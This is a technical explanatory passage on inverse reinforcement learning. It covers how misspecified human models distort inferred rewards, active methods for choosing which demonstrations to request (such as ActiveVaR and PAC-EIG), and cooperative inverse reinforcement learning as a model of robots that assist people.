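No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the error with a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways.

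They proved that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the person's policy can produce a distance arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose a person values stepping right 0.01 more than stepping left. With β = 1, they step right 50.25% of the time. If the robot's estimate is 49.75%, it will infer the opposite preference. The distance is then at its maximum, but a robot that acts on the wrong preference loses only 0.01 per step. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that small errors usually do serious damage, because people who demonstrate a task usually have stronger preferences than this.

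A slightly wrong discount factor can also produce a badly wrong reward. In the earlier example, action a gives 1 and leads to x, while action b gives 0 and leads to y. A person with γ = 0.89 and β = 1 chooses action a 73% of the time. If the robot assumes γ = 0.9, a reward of −899 for a followed by 1,000 on leaving x fits this behaviour perfectly, because −899 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1. But with the person's discount factor, this reward makes a worth −899 + 890 = −9, so b would be better. Skalse and Abate proved that this problem exists however close the two discount factors are, and that small errors in the transition probabilities have the same effect.

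The example depends on enormous rewards that almost cancel. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 5 would make such rewards practically impossible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. Bayesian IRL is therefore safer than the theorems suggest if its prior is good. But the designer then depends on the prior to correct for errors in the model of the person, and the recordings don't test the prior either.

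Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They identified conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so a better model guarantees a tighter bound. They supported this with experiments on simulated and human data. Without those conditions, they also constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward.

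Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measured the ordinary distance between rewards, which can be tiny even when two rewards rank policies in opposite ways. The proof by Hong and colleagues also requires a condition called strong log-concavity, and they did not establish whether it usually holds. These objections are fair, but the two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate describe the worst case, while Hong and colleagues describe cases that satisfy extra conditions. A designer cannot tell from either result which case applies to a particular household.

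Errors in β are easier to handle, because a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the person's shortfall, measured by the robot's assumptions, is at most

(β′/β − 1)² × C

where β′ is the person's coefficient, β is the assumed one, and C depends on the reward and the environments. If β′ is 10% higher than β, the first factor is 0.01, and if it is 50% higher, the factor is 0.25.

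A wrong β still matters when there are few recordings, because it changes how confident the robot becomes, as it did with Brown and Niekum's regret bounds.

Researchers are also replacing the fixed discount factor with more realistic models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) deals with people who look further ahead in some states than in others.

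### Inferring β along with the reward

A robot can infer β together with the reward instead of assuming a value for β, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did in 2011. If no candidate reward explains the person's actions well, a low β becomes most probable, and the robot draws only weak conclusions about the reward.

Suppose a person in the corridor of five cells paces from cell 3 to cell 4 and back twice while on the phone. The robot considers only two goals, cell 1 and cell 5. With β fixed at 5, it would be 87% sure that the goal was cell 1, because turning back at cell 4 is a particularly bad mistake for someone who wants cell 5. Suppose instead that the robot starts by treating β = 0 and β = 5 as equally probable. The pacing is about three million times as probable with β = 0 as with β = 5, so the robot concludes that the person's steps have nothing to do with either goal and leaves both at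 50%.

This is a useful safeguard for a robot whose list of possible rewards is incomplete. For example, a robot arm that has no feature for its distance from a laptop shouldn't become confident about some other feature when a person steers it away from the laptop.

Fitting β separately for each reward doesn't protect the robot when a wrong reward fits well. In the earlier example, a person takes the long way ten times because they believe the gap is blocked. If they want only the rack, the best fit is random choice, which gives the ten trips a probability of about 0.001. If they also like being at the stove, a β of 50 gives the trips a probability of 0.90. Making the same mistake every time therefore results in a high estimate of the person's reliability under the wrong reward. Fitting β separately favours that reward by a factor of more than 900, compared with 198 when β was fixed at 1.

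A single value of β may also be too few, because a person may be careful about some features of the task and ignore others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) therefore uses a separate rationality coefficient for each feature. People first demonstrate the task as usual and later give targeted demonstrations. The reward stays the same across both sets, but the coefficients can differ, so careless handling of a feature in the first set counts for less when the robot infers the reward. The researchers tuned the high and low values of β on simulated human feedback, so they still need a model of how attention affects real people's behavior.

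### Corrections, orders and comparisons as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a robot can use the same calculation to learn from many kinds of human behaviour besides complete demonstrations. For each kind, the designer specifies the options the person was choosing from and the robot trajectory that corresponds to each option. The softmax then gives the probability of the person's choice, with the total reward along each option's trajectory in place of the Q*-value.

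When a person compares two trajectories the robot has shown, those two are the options. An order such as "Avoid the rug" is a choice among possible instructions. For each instruction, the formula uses the average reward of all the trajectories that obey it.

A person who presses the off switch chooses to stop the robot where it is rather than let it carry on. Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug, and stopping is worth 0. If the rug is harmless, carrying on is worth 8, so with β = 1 the person presses the switch with probability 0.0003. If the rug matters to them, carrying on is worth −2, and the probability is 0.88. A single press therefore raises the robot's estimate of the probability that the rug matters from 1% to 96%. The robot would be mistaken to draw this conclusion if the person only wanted quiet to answer the phone.

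When a person corrects a robot by pushing its arm, the robot records how far the push moved the arm at that moment and extends the change smoothly along the rest of its planned path. It then treats the new path as the person's choice among all the paths that other pushes would have produced. One push usually changes several things. Pushing the arm down may bring a mug closer to the table and move it away from the person's face, and either could be the reason for the push. A robot that keeps a posterior can hold both explanations until another push distinguishes them, while a robot with a single estimate has to decide immediately how much of the change to attribute to each.

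If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward, the robot can multiply the likelihoods of the pieces, as it does for the steps in a demonstration. Multiplying them is wrong when the person can choose which kind of feedback to give. Someone who presses the off switch when they could have pushed the arm has also revealed that no push seemed good enough. Jeon and colleagues therefore added a second softmax, with its own β, for the choice between kinds of feedback.

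They tested this in a simulated grid with lava, where a person could correct the robot or turn it off. When every possible correction led through lava, the person usually turned the robot off, and a robot that considered the unused corrections became more certain that lava was bad. When the person corrected the robot instead, it learned more about how much reaching the goal mattered. In new grids, it had lower regret than a robot that ignored the choice of feedback, and this advantage grew when the person chose the type of feedback more reliably.

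Each new kind of feedback also needs its own list of options, and Jeon and colleagues call a possible error in that list a major concern. For example, a person may not know that they can push the robot's arm. If the robot assumes they know, it will treat their use of the off switch as a rejection of every correction they might have made.

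## Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

Up to now, the person has usually decided what to demonstrate. Someone who washes up every evening may show the robot the trip from the sink to the rack a hundred times and never show it what to do with a mug left by the stove. A robot that keeps a posterior can work out which demonstrations it is missing and ask for them. Researchers call this active inverse reinforcement learning. ED-BIRL did it by changing the room, whereas most of the methods below leave the room alone and choose only where the person starts:

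1. Compute the posterior from the recordings so far.
2. Score each possible starting state by how useful a demonstration from there would be.
3. Ask the person to demonstrate from the state with the highest score.
4. Add the answer to the recordings and return to step 1.

The answer can be a single action or a whole trajectory. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the score.

The right score depends on what the robot's designer wants. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes learning the reward from learning to act well. For a scientist studying what mice want in a maze, any demonstration that narrows the posterior is useful. But if a household robot's posterior puts the penalty for stepping in a puddle between 5 and 50, and the robot would walk around the puddle at any penalty in that range,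 learning the exact penalty won't change what it does.

### Policy entropy

*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) introduced the first IRL program that chooses which demonstrations to request. The program asks what the person would do in the state where the sampled reward functions differ most in their predictions. It measures this difference by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

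For each sampled reward, the program computes the probability of each action a in state s. It sorts these probabilities into K equal buckets between 0 and 1 and finds the share μ(a,k) of samples that fall in each bucket. The score is the entropy of these shares, averaged over the actions:

H(s) = −(1/|A|) Σ μ(a,k) log μ(a,k)

The sum is over all actions and buckets, and |A| is the number of actions.

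In one test, the states were 21 positions on a line from −1 to 1, and the reward was highest near 0.15. The first demonstration covered only the two ends. The program then requested demonstrations at positions 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, much as a person would find the peak by repeatedly halving the interval.

On a 15 by 15 grid where only the position of the goal was unknown, the program needed about a third as many demonstrated actions when it chose its questions as when it asked at random to reach the same accuracy. On a 10 by 10 grid where every square had its own independent reward, choosing the questions gave no clear advantage. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that if any policy could be optimal under some possible reward, an answer in one state gives no information about the best action elsewhere, so the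 robot has to ask about every state. Active learning therefore helps more when the prior connects the rewards of different states, because one answer then gives information about several of them.

A robot that chooses questions by policy entropy can also ask about a state where it already knows the best action. In an example by Bajgar and colleagues, there are two states, each with two actions that end the task, and β is 2. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other gives 1. In the second state, each action independently gives 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. The robot knows the best action in the first state but not in the second. In the first state, the person's probability of choosing the better action depends on whether its reward is 5 or 7, so the policy entropy is 1 bit. In the second state, the person is indifferent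 with probability 0.82 and prefers each action with probability 0.09, so the entropy is 0.86 bits. The robot therefore asks about the first state, where the answer won't change which action it takes.

This example works only with extremely narrow buckets, because the two probabilities in the first state are 0.9997 and 0.999994. With the ten buckets that Bajgar and colleagues used in their experiments, both fall into the top bucket, so the entropy is 0. The problem returns if we change the rewards from 5 and 7 to 1.2 and 2, because the probabilities become about 0.60 and 0.88, which fall into different buckets.

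A more general weakness is that policy entropy ignores how much a mistake would cost and whether the robot will ever reach the state. Two years after the first method, Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, scored each question by the improvement it should bring:

gain(s) = Σ P(a | s) × (value of the new policy − value of the old policy)

The sum is over the possible answers a. For each answer, the program updates the posterior, plans for the new mean reward and compares the two policies from the robot's current state.

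Two scores for choosing questions, policy entropy and expected gain, were tested on a grid of 441 squares with 2,500 candidate reward functions. With γ = 0.2, when only the next few steps matter, policy entropy did about as well as random questions because it spread its questions over the whole grid. The expected gain favoured questions about squares near the robot. At γ = 0.99, policy entropy was ahead after the fourth and fifth questions. The expected gain is the best possible score for a single question, but choosing the best question each time doesn't always give the best sequence. It also takes a lot of computation, since the program has to plan again for every possible answer in every state.

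### Value at risk of the regret

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced ActiveVaR, a method that needs less computation and also accounts for the policy's performance. It takes the policy that is optimal for the most probable reward and scores each state by the value at risk (VaR) of that policy's regret when starting from that state. The VaR is usually the level that the regret stays at or below with probability 0.95. The calculation can reuse the Q*-values that the sampler has already computed.

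With ActiveVaR, the robot can also stop asking for demonstrations once the highest score falls below a threshold, which the designer can set as a percentage of the best possible value. Policy entropy has no natural threshold, because a given number of bits doesn't correspond to a given loss.

The researchers applied the method to a robot that sets a table. In one task it had to put a vase in the centre of a table without placing it on any of four other objects, and in the other it had to put a spoon in a bowl among six distracting objects. A single demonstration of the vase task could mean that the person wants the vase in the centre, or that they want it near a particular cup. The reward was a weighted sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each object and nine at fixed points on the table, so it could represent either kind of preference.

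Here the robot chose arrangements of the objects instead of starting states. It generated 50 random arrangements and found the best place for the item in each, according to the most probable reward. It measured how far this place was from the best place under each sampled reward, and asked about the arrangement with the highest 0.95 VaR of that distance. Across 100 trials, this led to smaller placement errors than asking about random arrangements. The bound on the error also held and became tighter with more demonstrations. However, a program supplied all the answers, and the researchers used the physical robot only to check the reward weights afterwards.

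ActiveVaR can choose the wrong state because regret from a starting state includes mistakes made later. Bajgar and colleagues show this with another two-state example. In the first state, one action gives a reward of +2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. In the second state, one action gives +10 and the other −10, and both end the task. The robot doesn't know which action is which in either state.

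Suppose γ = 0.9. From the second state, the robot's policy is wrong with probability 0.5 and then loses 20. From the first state, it is wrong in both states with probability 0.25 and then loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. At α = 0.9, the first state scores 22 and the second scores 20, so the robot asks about the first. The table shows the expected regret if the answer settles which action is better in the state the robot asks about.

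| | From the first state | From the second state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 11 | 10 | 10.5 |
| After asking about the first state | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| After asking about the second state | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Asking about the second state would have been far better. (Bajgar and colleagues give the initial average as 6 + 10γ, but it should be 6 + 5γ.) The problem arises only when the person answers with a single action. If the person demonstrates a whole trajectory from the first state, the robot observes both choices, so ActiveVaR has picked the better starting point.

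### Action entropy and the jail

In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a score for whole trajectories. For each state, it takes the robot's current prediction of the person's action, averaged over the posterior, and computes the entropy of that prediction. It then adds up these entropies along the trajectory that the robot expects from starting state s₀:

score(s₀) = E[Σ H(predicted action in sₜ)]

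This score is high when the robot can't predict what the person will do. But a person can be unpredictable even when the robot has nothing left to learn. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All five actions there have the same result, so a Boltzmann-rational person picks each with probability 0.2. The entropy stays at log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, at every step, the highest possible with five actions. A robot using this score therefore keeps asking for the same demonstration from the jail and never learns anything from it.

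Policy entropy avoids this problem. Every sampled reward gives each action in the jail a probability of 0.2, so the probabilities are the same across samples and the score is 0.

### Expected information gain

To avoid asking for uninformative demonstrations like the one in the jail, a robot can take the unpredictability of the answer and subtract the unpredictability that would remain if it knew the reward. The difference is the expected information gain (EIG), the number of bits the answer is expected to reveal about the reward. In the jail, the EIG is 2.32 − 2.32 = 0 bits.

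In the corridor with two equally likely goals, the robot predicts that a person at cell 3 is equally likely to step left or right, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty about the step. If the robot knew the goal, it would expect the person to step toward the goal 84.7% of the time, which still leaves 0.62 bits of uncertainty. Observing one step from cell 3 should therefore provide 0.38 bits of information about the goal.

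Bajgar and colleagues call this score Reward-EIG when the robot wants information about the reward. For trajectories, they compute it as

Reward-EIG(s₀) = E[log P(τ | R, s₀) − log P(τ | s₀)]

where τ is the trajectory and the average is over sampled rewards and the trajectories each would produce. This suits the scientist with the mice. A robot that only has to walk around the puddle would waste questions on how bad the puddle is.

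Asking for the demonstration that gives the most information about the regret of the robot's policy can fail to improve performance. Suppose one action gives 0 and the other two give +50 and −100, but the robot doesn't know which of those two is which. It chooses the safe action, because each of the others averages −25. Its regret is then 50 in both cases, so there is no uncertainty about the regret and the score is 0, although a single answer could gain the robot 50.

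Bajgar and colleagues therefore compare the robot's action with each alternative separately. If the robot would take action π(s), its immediate regret relative to action a is

max(0, Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,π(s)))

In the example, this is 50 or 0 for each of the two risky actions, with equal probability, so asking is worthwhile again.

### PAC-EIG

PAC-EIG uses these comparisons to work towards a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that its regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For every state and alternative action, it gives the robot's choice one of three labels:

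- correct, if the immediate regret is 0
- nearly correct, if it is above 0 but below ε(1 − γ)
- wrong, if it is ε(1 − γ) or more

A starting state's score is the information a demonstration from there is expected to give about all the labels together. To estimate it, the program samples Q*-values from the posterior, computes the labels for each sample, simulates the person's trajectories, and measures how much more likely each trajectory is once the labels are known. While the robot is still learning, its policy is to take the action most likely to be optimal in each state.

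The labels don't record how wrong an action is. In the example with rewards of ±2 and ±10, PAC-EIG would score the second state clearly higher only if the designer set the tolerance loose enough that losing 4 didn't count as wrong. With a tight tolerance, Bajgar and colleagues expect it to score the two states equally. The basic version also gives a state the robot visits constantly the same weight as one it hardly ever reaches. A weighted version multiplies each immediate regret by the expected discounted number of visits to the state.

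### Why the robot eventually stops asking

Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations that PAC-EIG needs. The proof has three steps.

First, suppose no policy meets the PAC condition yet. If the robot lost less than (1 − γ)ε in every state, its total discounted loss would be less than ε, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). So whenever the regret reaches ε, the robot's choice is wrong in at least one state, meaning it loses at least (1 − γ)ε there. The regret reaches ε with probability above δ, so in at least one of the |S| states the choice is wrong with probability at least δ/|S|.

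Second, the robot's choice in that state is also correct with probability at least 1/|A|, because the robot took the action most likely to be optimal. If another action is better by (1 − γ)ε, a Boltzmann-rational person is at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as likely to take it as the robot's choice. If the robot's choice is correct, the person takes it at least as often as any alternative. Because the person behaves differently in these two cases, observing them provides a minimum amount of information about the labels.

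Third, the labels contain a finite amount of uncertainty, and every demonstration removes at least the minimum on average. Dividing the total by the minimum gives the limit:

4 ln 3 |S|² |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ / (δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

The limit grows with the square of the number of states and roughly the seventh power of the number of actions. Halving δ doubles the limit, and halving a small ε roughly quadruples it. The limit is also higher when the person is less reliable, because a low β makes the two cases in the second step harder to tell apart.

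The formula is useless for predicting how many demonstrations a robot will need. For a grid of 100 squares with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it gives an upper limit of about nine trillion, but about 50 were enough in practice. The limit is so high because the proof has to cover the worst case, where the person could be only 4% more likely to take the better action with those settings. The result is still valuable because it shows that a robot using PAC-EIG can't get stuck in a jail.

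Bajgar and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect demonstrations, but Melo and Lopes had already proved a limit that allows for mistakes. Their limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, but it requires a finite list of candidates that includes the true one, a single best action in each state, and a special structure connecting the candidates' policies. Their model of mistakes is also simpler, since it treats all suboptimal actions in a state as equally likely. Bajgar and colleagues' 2025 result is new for Boltzmann-rational people and for a target stated in terms of regret.

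### Results on grids and in Lunar Lander

Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on three kinds of grid, with 16 random instances of each. The first was the grid with the jail, where the robot knew the goal but not the penalties for mud, water and lava. With action entropy, the robot selected the jail every time and learned nothing. Both kinds of information gain led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 instances.

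The second was a grid of 100 squares with random rewards, where the task always started from one of two squares and the person answered with single actions. The weighted version of PAC-EIG reached zero regret by question 50 and also met the PAC condition with ε = δ = 0.1. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR had clearly higher regret, although they narrowed the posterior over rewards about as well. Basic PAC-EIG did no better than those two, so the improvement came from the weighting, which concentrates on squares the robot would visit. This is the clearest case in the experiments of methods narrowing the posterior without a matching reduction in regret.

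On the third kind, a grid of 64 squares where the task could start anywhere, learning the reward also improved the policy, and Reward-EIG, PAC-EIG and ActiveVaR did about equally well. Action entropy stopped improving after about 50 questions because it kept selecting squares where several actions were similarly good. ActiveVaR therefore seems a reasonable choice when a robot may have to start from any square, despite its failure in the two-state example.

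These experiments used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk to sample the posterior, which took between five seconds and five minutes per question, and five minutes is a long time for a person to wait. Scoring the states added almost no time.

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues replaced the sampler with QVIRL, which provides the distribution over Q*-values that these scores need. On random grids of 64 squares, QVIRL, ValueWalk and AVRIL each used Reward-EIG to request up to 30 five-step trajectories. QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after ten questions. AVRIL's uncertainty probably changed too little after each answer to help choose a useful next question.

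They also tested QVIRL in Lunar Lander, where the state is a list of eight numbers, six of them continuous. The program began with one landing by an expert, then repeatedly chose one of 100 candidate states and received the expert's next ten steps from there. Over ten runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did substantially better than random choices. The experiment didn't include PAC-EIG, and it relied on a modified simulator that could place the spacecraft in any chosen state, in mid-air and already moving, which nobody could do for a real pilot.

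### What the methods assume about the person

The PAC guarantee covers only finite sets of states and actions and requires the correct transition probabilities, so it doesn't apply to Lunar Lander. All the methods also need someone to answer their queries, and in these tests simulated experts gave nearly all the answers. Cui and Niekum point out that people aren't used to choosing the best action for a single situation out of context. A driver can easily drive for a minute but may struggle to say which way to steer in a still picture. Asking for trajectories helps, but someone still has to put the mug by the stove before the demonstration begins.

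The scores do not include the time a question takes or the chance that the person is unavailable. This is acceptable in a teaching session, but a robot working beside someone also has to decide whether a question is worth the interruption.

A more serious problem is that the methods still assume that β is known and that mistakes are independent. If the person wrongly believes that the gap is blocked, each further demonstration from the sink makes the robot more confident that the person likes being at the stove. Because the 1 − δ in the PAC condition is a probability under the robot's posterior, the robot could meet the condition, stop asking, and carry every mug past the stove.

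## Why reproducing a task is not the same as helping

Suppose the robot has asked all its questions and knows the person's reward function exactly. It can put mugs in the rack in any kitchen it has a map of. But if it is at the sink while the person is washing up, it still has no way to work out whether to carry a mug, ask a question, wait or keep out of the way.

### A plan with no person in it

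To replay a task, the robot takes the MDP in which it watched the person and puts itself in the person's place. The states now describe the robot and its mug, and the transition probabilities give the results of the robot's own actions. Nobody else is in the model, so nothing changes while the robot stands still. Until the mug is in the rack, this means that

Q*(s, wait) = γV*(s)

where V*(s) is the value of the best action in s. At the sink, going through the gap is worth 8.1, and waiting for one step is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. A robot that plans this way will never wait for someone.

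The person is now back in the room, at the sink with the robot. Each holds a washed mug that will be worth 10 in the rack. The gap has room for only one of them at a time. If both step into it, they collide and are back at the sink one step later. The table shows the combined value of the two mugs if the person enters the gap now or pauses for one step first, assuming the two avoid each other after any collision.

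| Robot's action | Person enters the gap now | Person pauses first |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the gap | 13.85 | 15.39 |
| Go past the stove | 15.39 | 14.58 |
| Wait one step | 15.39 | 13.85 |

The robot should enter the gap only if the probability that the person is about to enter it is below about 34%. The reward function doesn't include that probability. The robot could take it from the softmax, which predicts that a person with β = 5 enters the gap 98% of the time. But the recordings show someone alone in a kitchen. A person who sees a robot at the gap may hold back, and a robot relying on that prediction would then go past the stove unnecessarily.

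The replay model also has no record of what the person has already done. If the person has salted the soup and the robot replays the recipe from the start, it will salt the soup again. A designer can add "salted" to the state, but dissolved salt is invisible, so the robot would have to notice the person adding it.

Asking a question has no value in this model either. An answer would change the robot's beliefs about the reward, but the robot computes the mean reward first and then plans as if it will stay fixed, so asking would only use up a step.

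Experiments with the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a small kitchen, show that knowing the reward isn't enough for an agent to work well with people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested agents that had trained with copies of themselves or with other agents. These agents did very well with their own copies, but when paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained with that model. The researchers found a weaker version of the same pattern with real people.

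*OvercookedV2* (2025) describes such failures in its simplest kitchen, where either cook can do every step of making onion soup. If a human player leaves plates on several counters, the trained agent may stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. Varying both the partners and the kitchens during training helps. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents trained this way coordinated better than agents trained with earlier methods, including in games with 73 human participants. Agents that had trained in only one kitchen failed in 100 new ones. All these agents learned by trial and error with the correct reward, so none of the failures came from inferring the wrong reward.

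*AvE* (2020) points out that correctly inferring the goal doesn't settle which role the person and the assistant should each play. The answer depends partly on what the person can do. Someone who can't raise an arm above the shoulder may want the same tidy cupboard as anyone else, but needs help with the top shelf. The robot in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) learns a partner's physical limits from earlier physical collaboration between the partner and someone else, then plans joint movements with that partner in a new environment.

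### A robot that wants coffee

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two flaws in having a robot watch a person, infer their reward and then act on it. The first is that the robot can adopt the person's reward as its own. If it infers from people's behaviour that they want coffee, it will then try to get coffee for itself rather than for them.

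This flaw appears when the reward depends on the actor's own state, such as having a cup of coffee in hand. When the robot replays the task, it takes the person's place, so it is rewarded for having the cup in its own gripper. The flaw doesn't show up with the mugs, because a mug in the rack is worth the same whoever put it there.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this easy to fix. The robot's fixed objective should be to maximise the person's reward, and it should get better at this as it learns what the reward is. The state then has to include both the person and the robot, so that it distinguishes "the person has coffee" from "the robot has coffee".

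The fix settles whose reward the robot serves, but the robot may still not know what that reward depends on. If the person has always made their own coffee, the recordings fit both someone who wants to drink coffee and someone who enjoys making it. The first would be pleased if the robot brought a cup, but the second might not be. No robot acted in any of the recordings, so they contain no evidence about how the person feels when a robot does part of the job. The posterior for that part of the reward is therefore the same as the prior, as with the rug that never appeared in the kitchen.

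### A person who knows the robot is watching

The second flaw is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and demonstrate what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long. The learner might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, then try making a cup, even if it turns out badly. Ordinary IRL does not model the teacher's explanations or the learner's questions and practice.

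Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore modelled the situation as a two-player game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), now also called an assistance game. The game starts with a random draw of the reward parameters, θ, which describe what the person wants. Only the person observes θ, but both players know the prior distribution it was drawn from. At each step, both players see the state and choose an action. The current state s, the person's action aᴴ and the robot's action aᴿ determine the probabilities of the next state, T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ). Both players then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and see what the other did.

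In CIRL, the person and the robot share a reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither teaching nor learning earns reward directly. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues also had a robot helping someone with a hidden goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment, whereas in CIRL the person chooses actions taking the robot into account.

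The paper's first theorem shows that such a game is easier to solve than it seems. In general, when two cooperating players each have private information, the difficulty of finding their best joint plan grows extremely fast with the size of the problem, because each has to reason about everything the other might have seen. In CIRL, the only private information is θ. One can therefore imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see and tells the person what to do for each possible θ, such as "if you prefer staples, make staples". The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker can't see the whole state. Each hidden state combines a world state and a value of θ.

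It follows that some best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ. A helpful robot should therefore remember the posterior from Bayesian IRL, provided it computes the likelihood from how the person actually behaves in the game. But the theorem describes the best two players could do if they agreed on a plan beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

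### Paperclips and staples

Replay is the deployment phase of an apprenticeship game, a special kind of CIRL game. The person and the robot first take turns in a learning phase, and then the robot acts alone. Because the robot learns nothing more during deployment, the mean-reward theorem from 2007 applies, and the robot should plan for the posterior mean of θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an office that needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The person acts once, making two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then acts once, making 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

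Suppose first that the robot expects the person to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the person makes two staples, the robot's posterior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. At θ = 1/6, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

IRL instead assumes that the person is an expert who takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is always worth 1. The expert therefore makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above, and might make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. After seeing two staples, a robot that assumes the person is an expert has a posterior mean of 1/4 for θ and makes 90 staples. After seeing one of each, it concludes that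 θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, compared with 45 for 90 of either item.

A person who knows how the robot will respond can add its output to their own:

| Person makes | Person's part | Robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 2θ | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

One of each is the best choice when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554), because 51 is then at least as large as both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ. At θ = 0.49, for example, the expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the total is 46.92. Making one of each gives up 0.02 at first but raises the total to 51.

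An expert demonstration isn't always the person's best response to a robot running IRL. The robot's policy is the best response to an expert, but when the reward parameter θ is close to 0.5, the person's best response to that policy is to stop acting like an expert. IRL's assumption that the person acts like an expert can therefore fail because the person understands how the robot learns.

The new behaviour is the equilibrium of the game. If the robot knows that the person makes one of each when the parameter is between 41/92 and 51/92, its posterior mean is still 0.5 after seeing one of each, and 41/184, or about 0.22, after seeing two staples. The robot therefore makes the same things as before, so neither player has a reason to change.

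A softmax model of the person doesn't remove the problem. With β = 1, the robot's posterior mean after two staples is about 0.35. The robot would switch to 50 of each only if the mean were above 4/9, so it still makes 90 staples, and the person's best response stays the same. The model allows for someone who makes one of each at θ = 0.49, but only as a slip from which the robot learns little, not as a deliberate choice.

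Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total by only 0.4% in this game, from 69 with an expert to 69.27 at the equilibrium. Even a robot that knew θ from the start would reach only 69.28. The theorem shows that expert demonstration isn't the best response in some games, and this game is a clear example, but it gives no reason to expect a large benefit in general.

Teaching can also make the result worse. If the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the average total falls to 68.1, which is lower than without teaching. At θ = 0.35, this signal leads to 50 of each and a total of 51, while making two staples would have led to 59.8. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, found a more extreme case in bandit games where the person doesn't yet know which option is best. If the person uses their choices purely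 as a code for what they have observed, the pair can learn as well as possible. But if the robot decodes the choices differently from how the person encoded them, the result can be arbitrarily bad.

### Demonstrations designed to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether teaching helps in a larger task by simulating a robot learning to move around a grid. The reward was a weighted sum of smooth bumps whose centres the robot knew. For the first half of the time, a simulated person steered the robot from the middle of the grid. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. It inferred the weights with maximum entropy IRL and used its estimate of the reward to plan its moves.

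The simulated person either followed the expert policy, which collects as much reward as possible, or chose an instructive path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the feature totals along the path, and φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect on average from someone whose weights are θ. The first term is the reward collected on the path, and the second is a penalty, scaled by η, for the difference between φ(τ) and φ_θ. Maximum entropy IRL fits weights to the observed totals, so a path with totals close to φ_θ moves the robot's estimate towards θ.

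In one example, the grid had two areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the maximum was but little else. A path chosen to teach the robot visited both areas, and the reward it inferred from that path was much closer to the true one.

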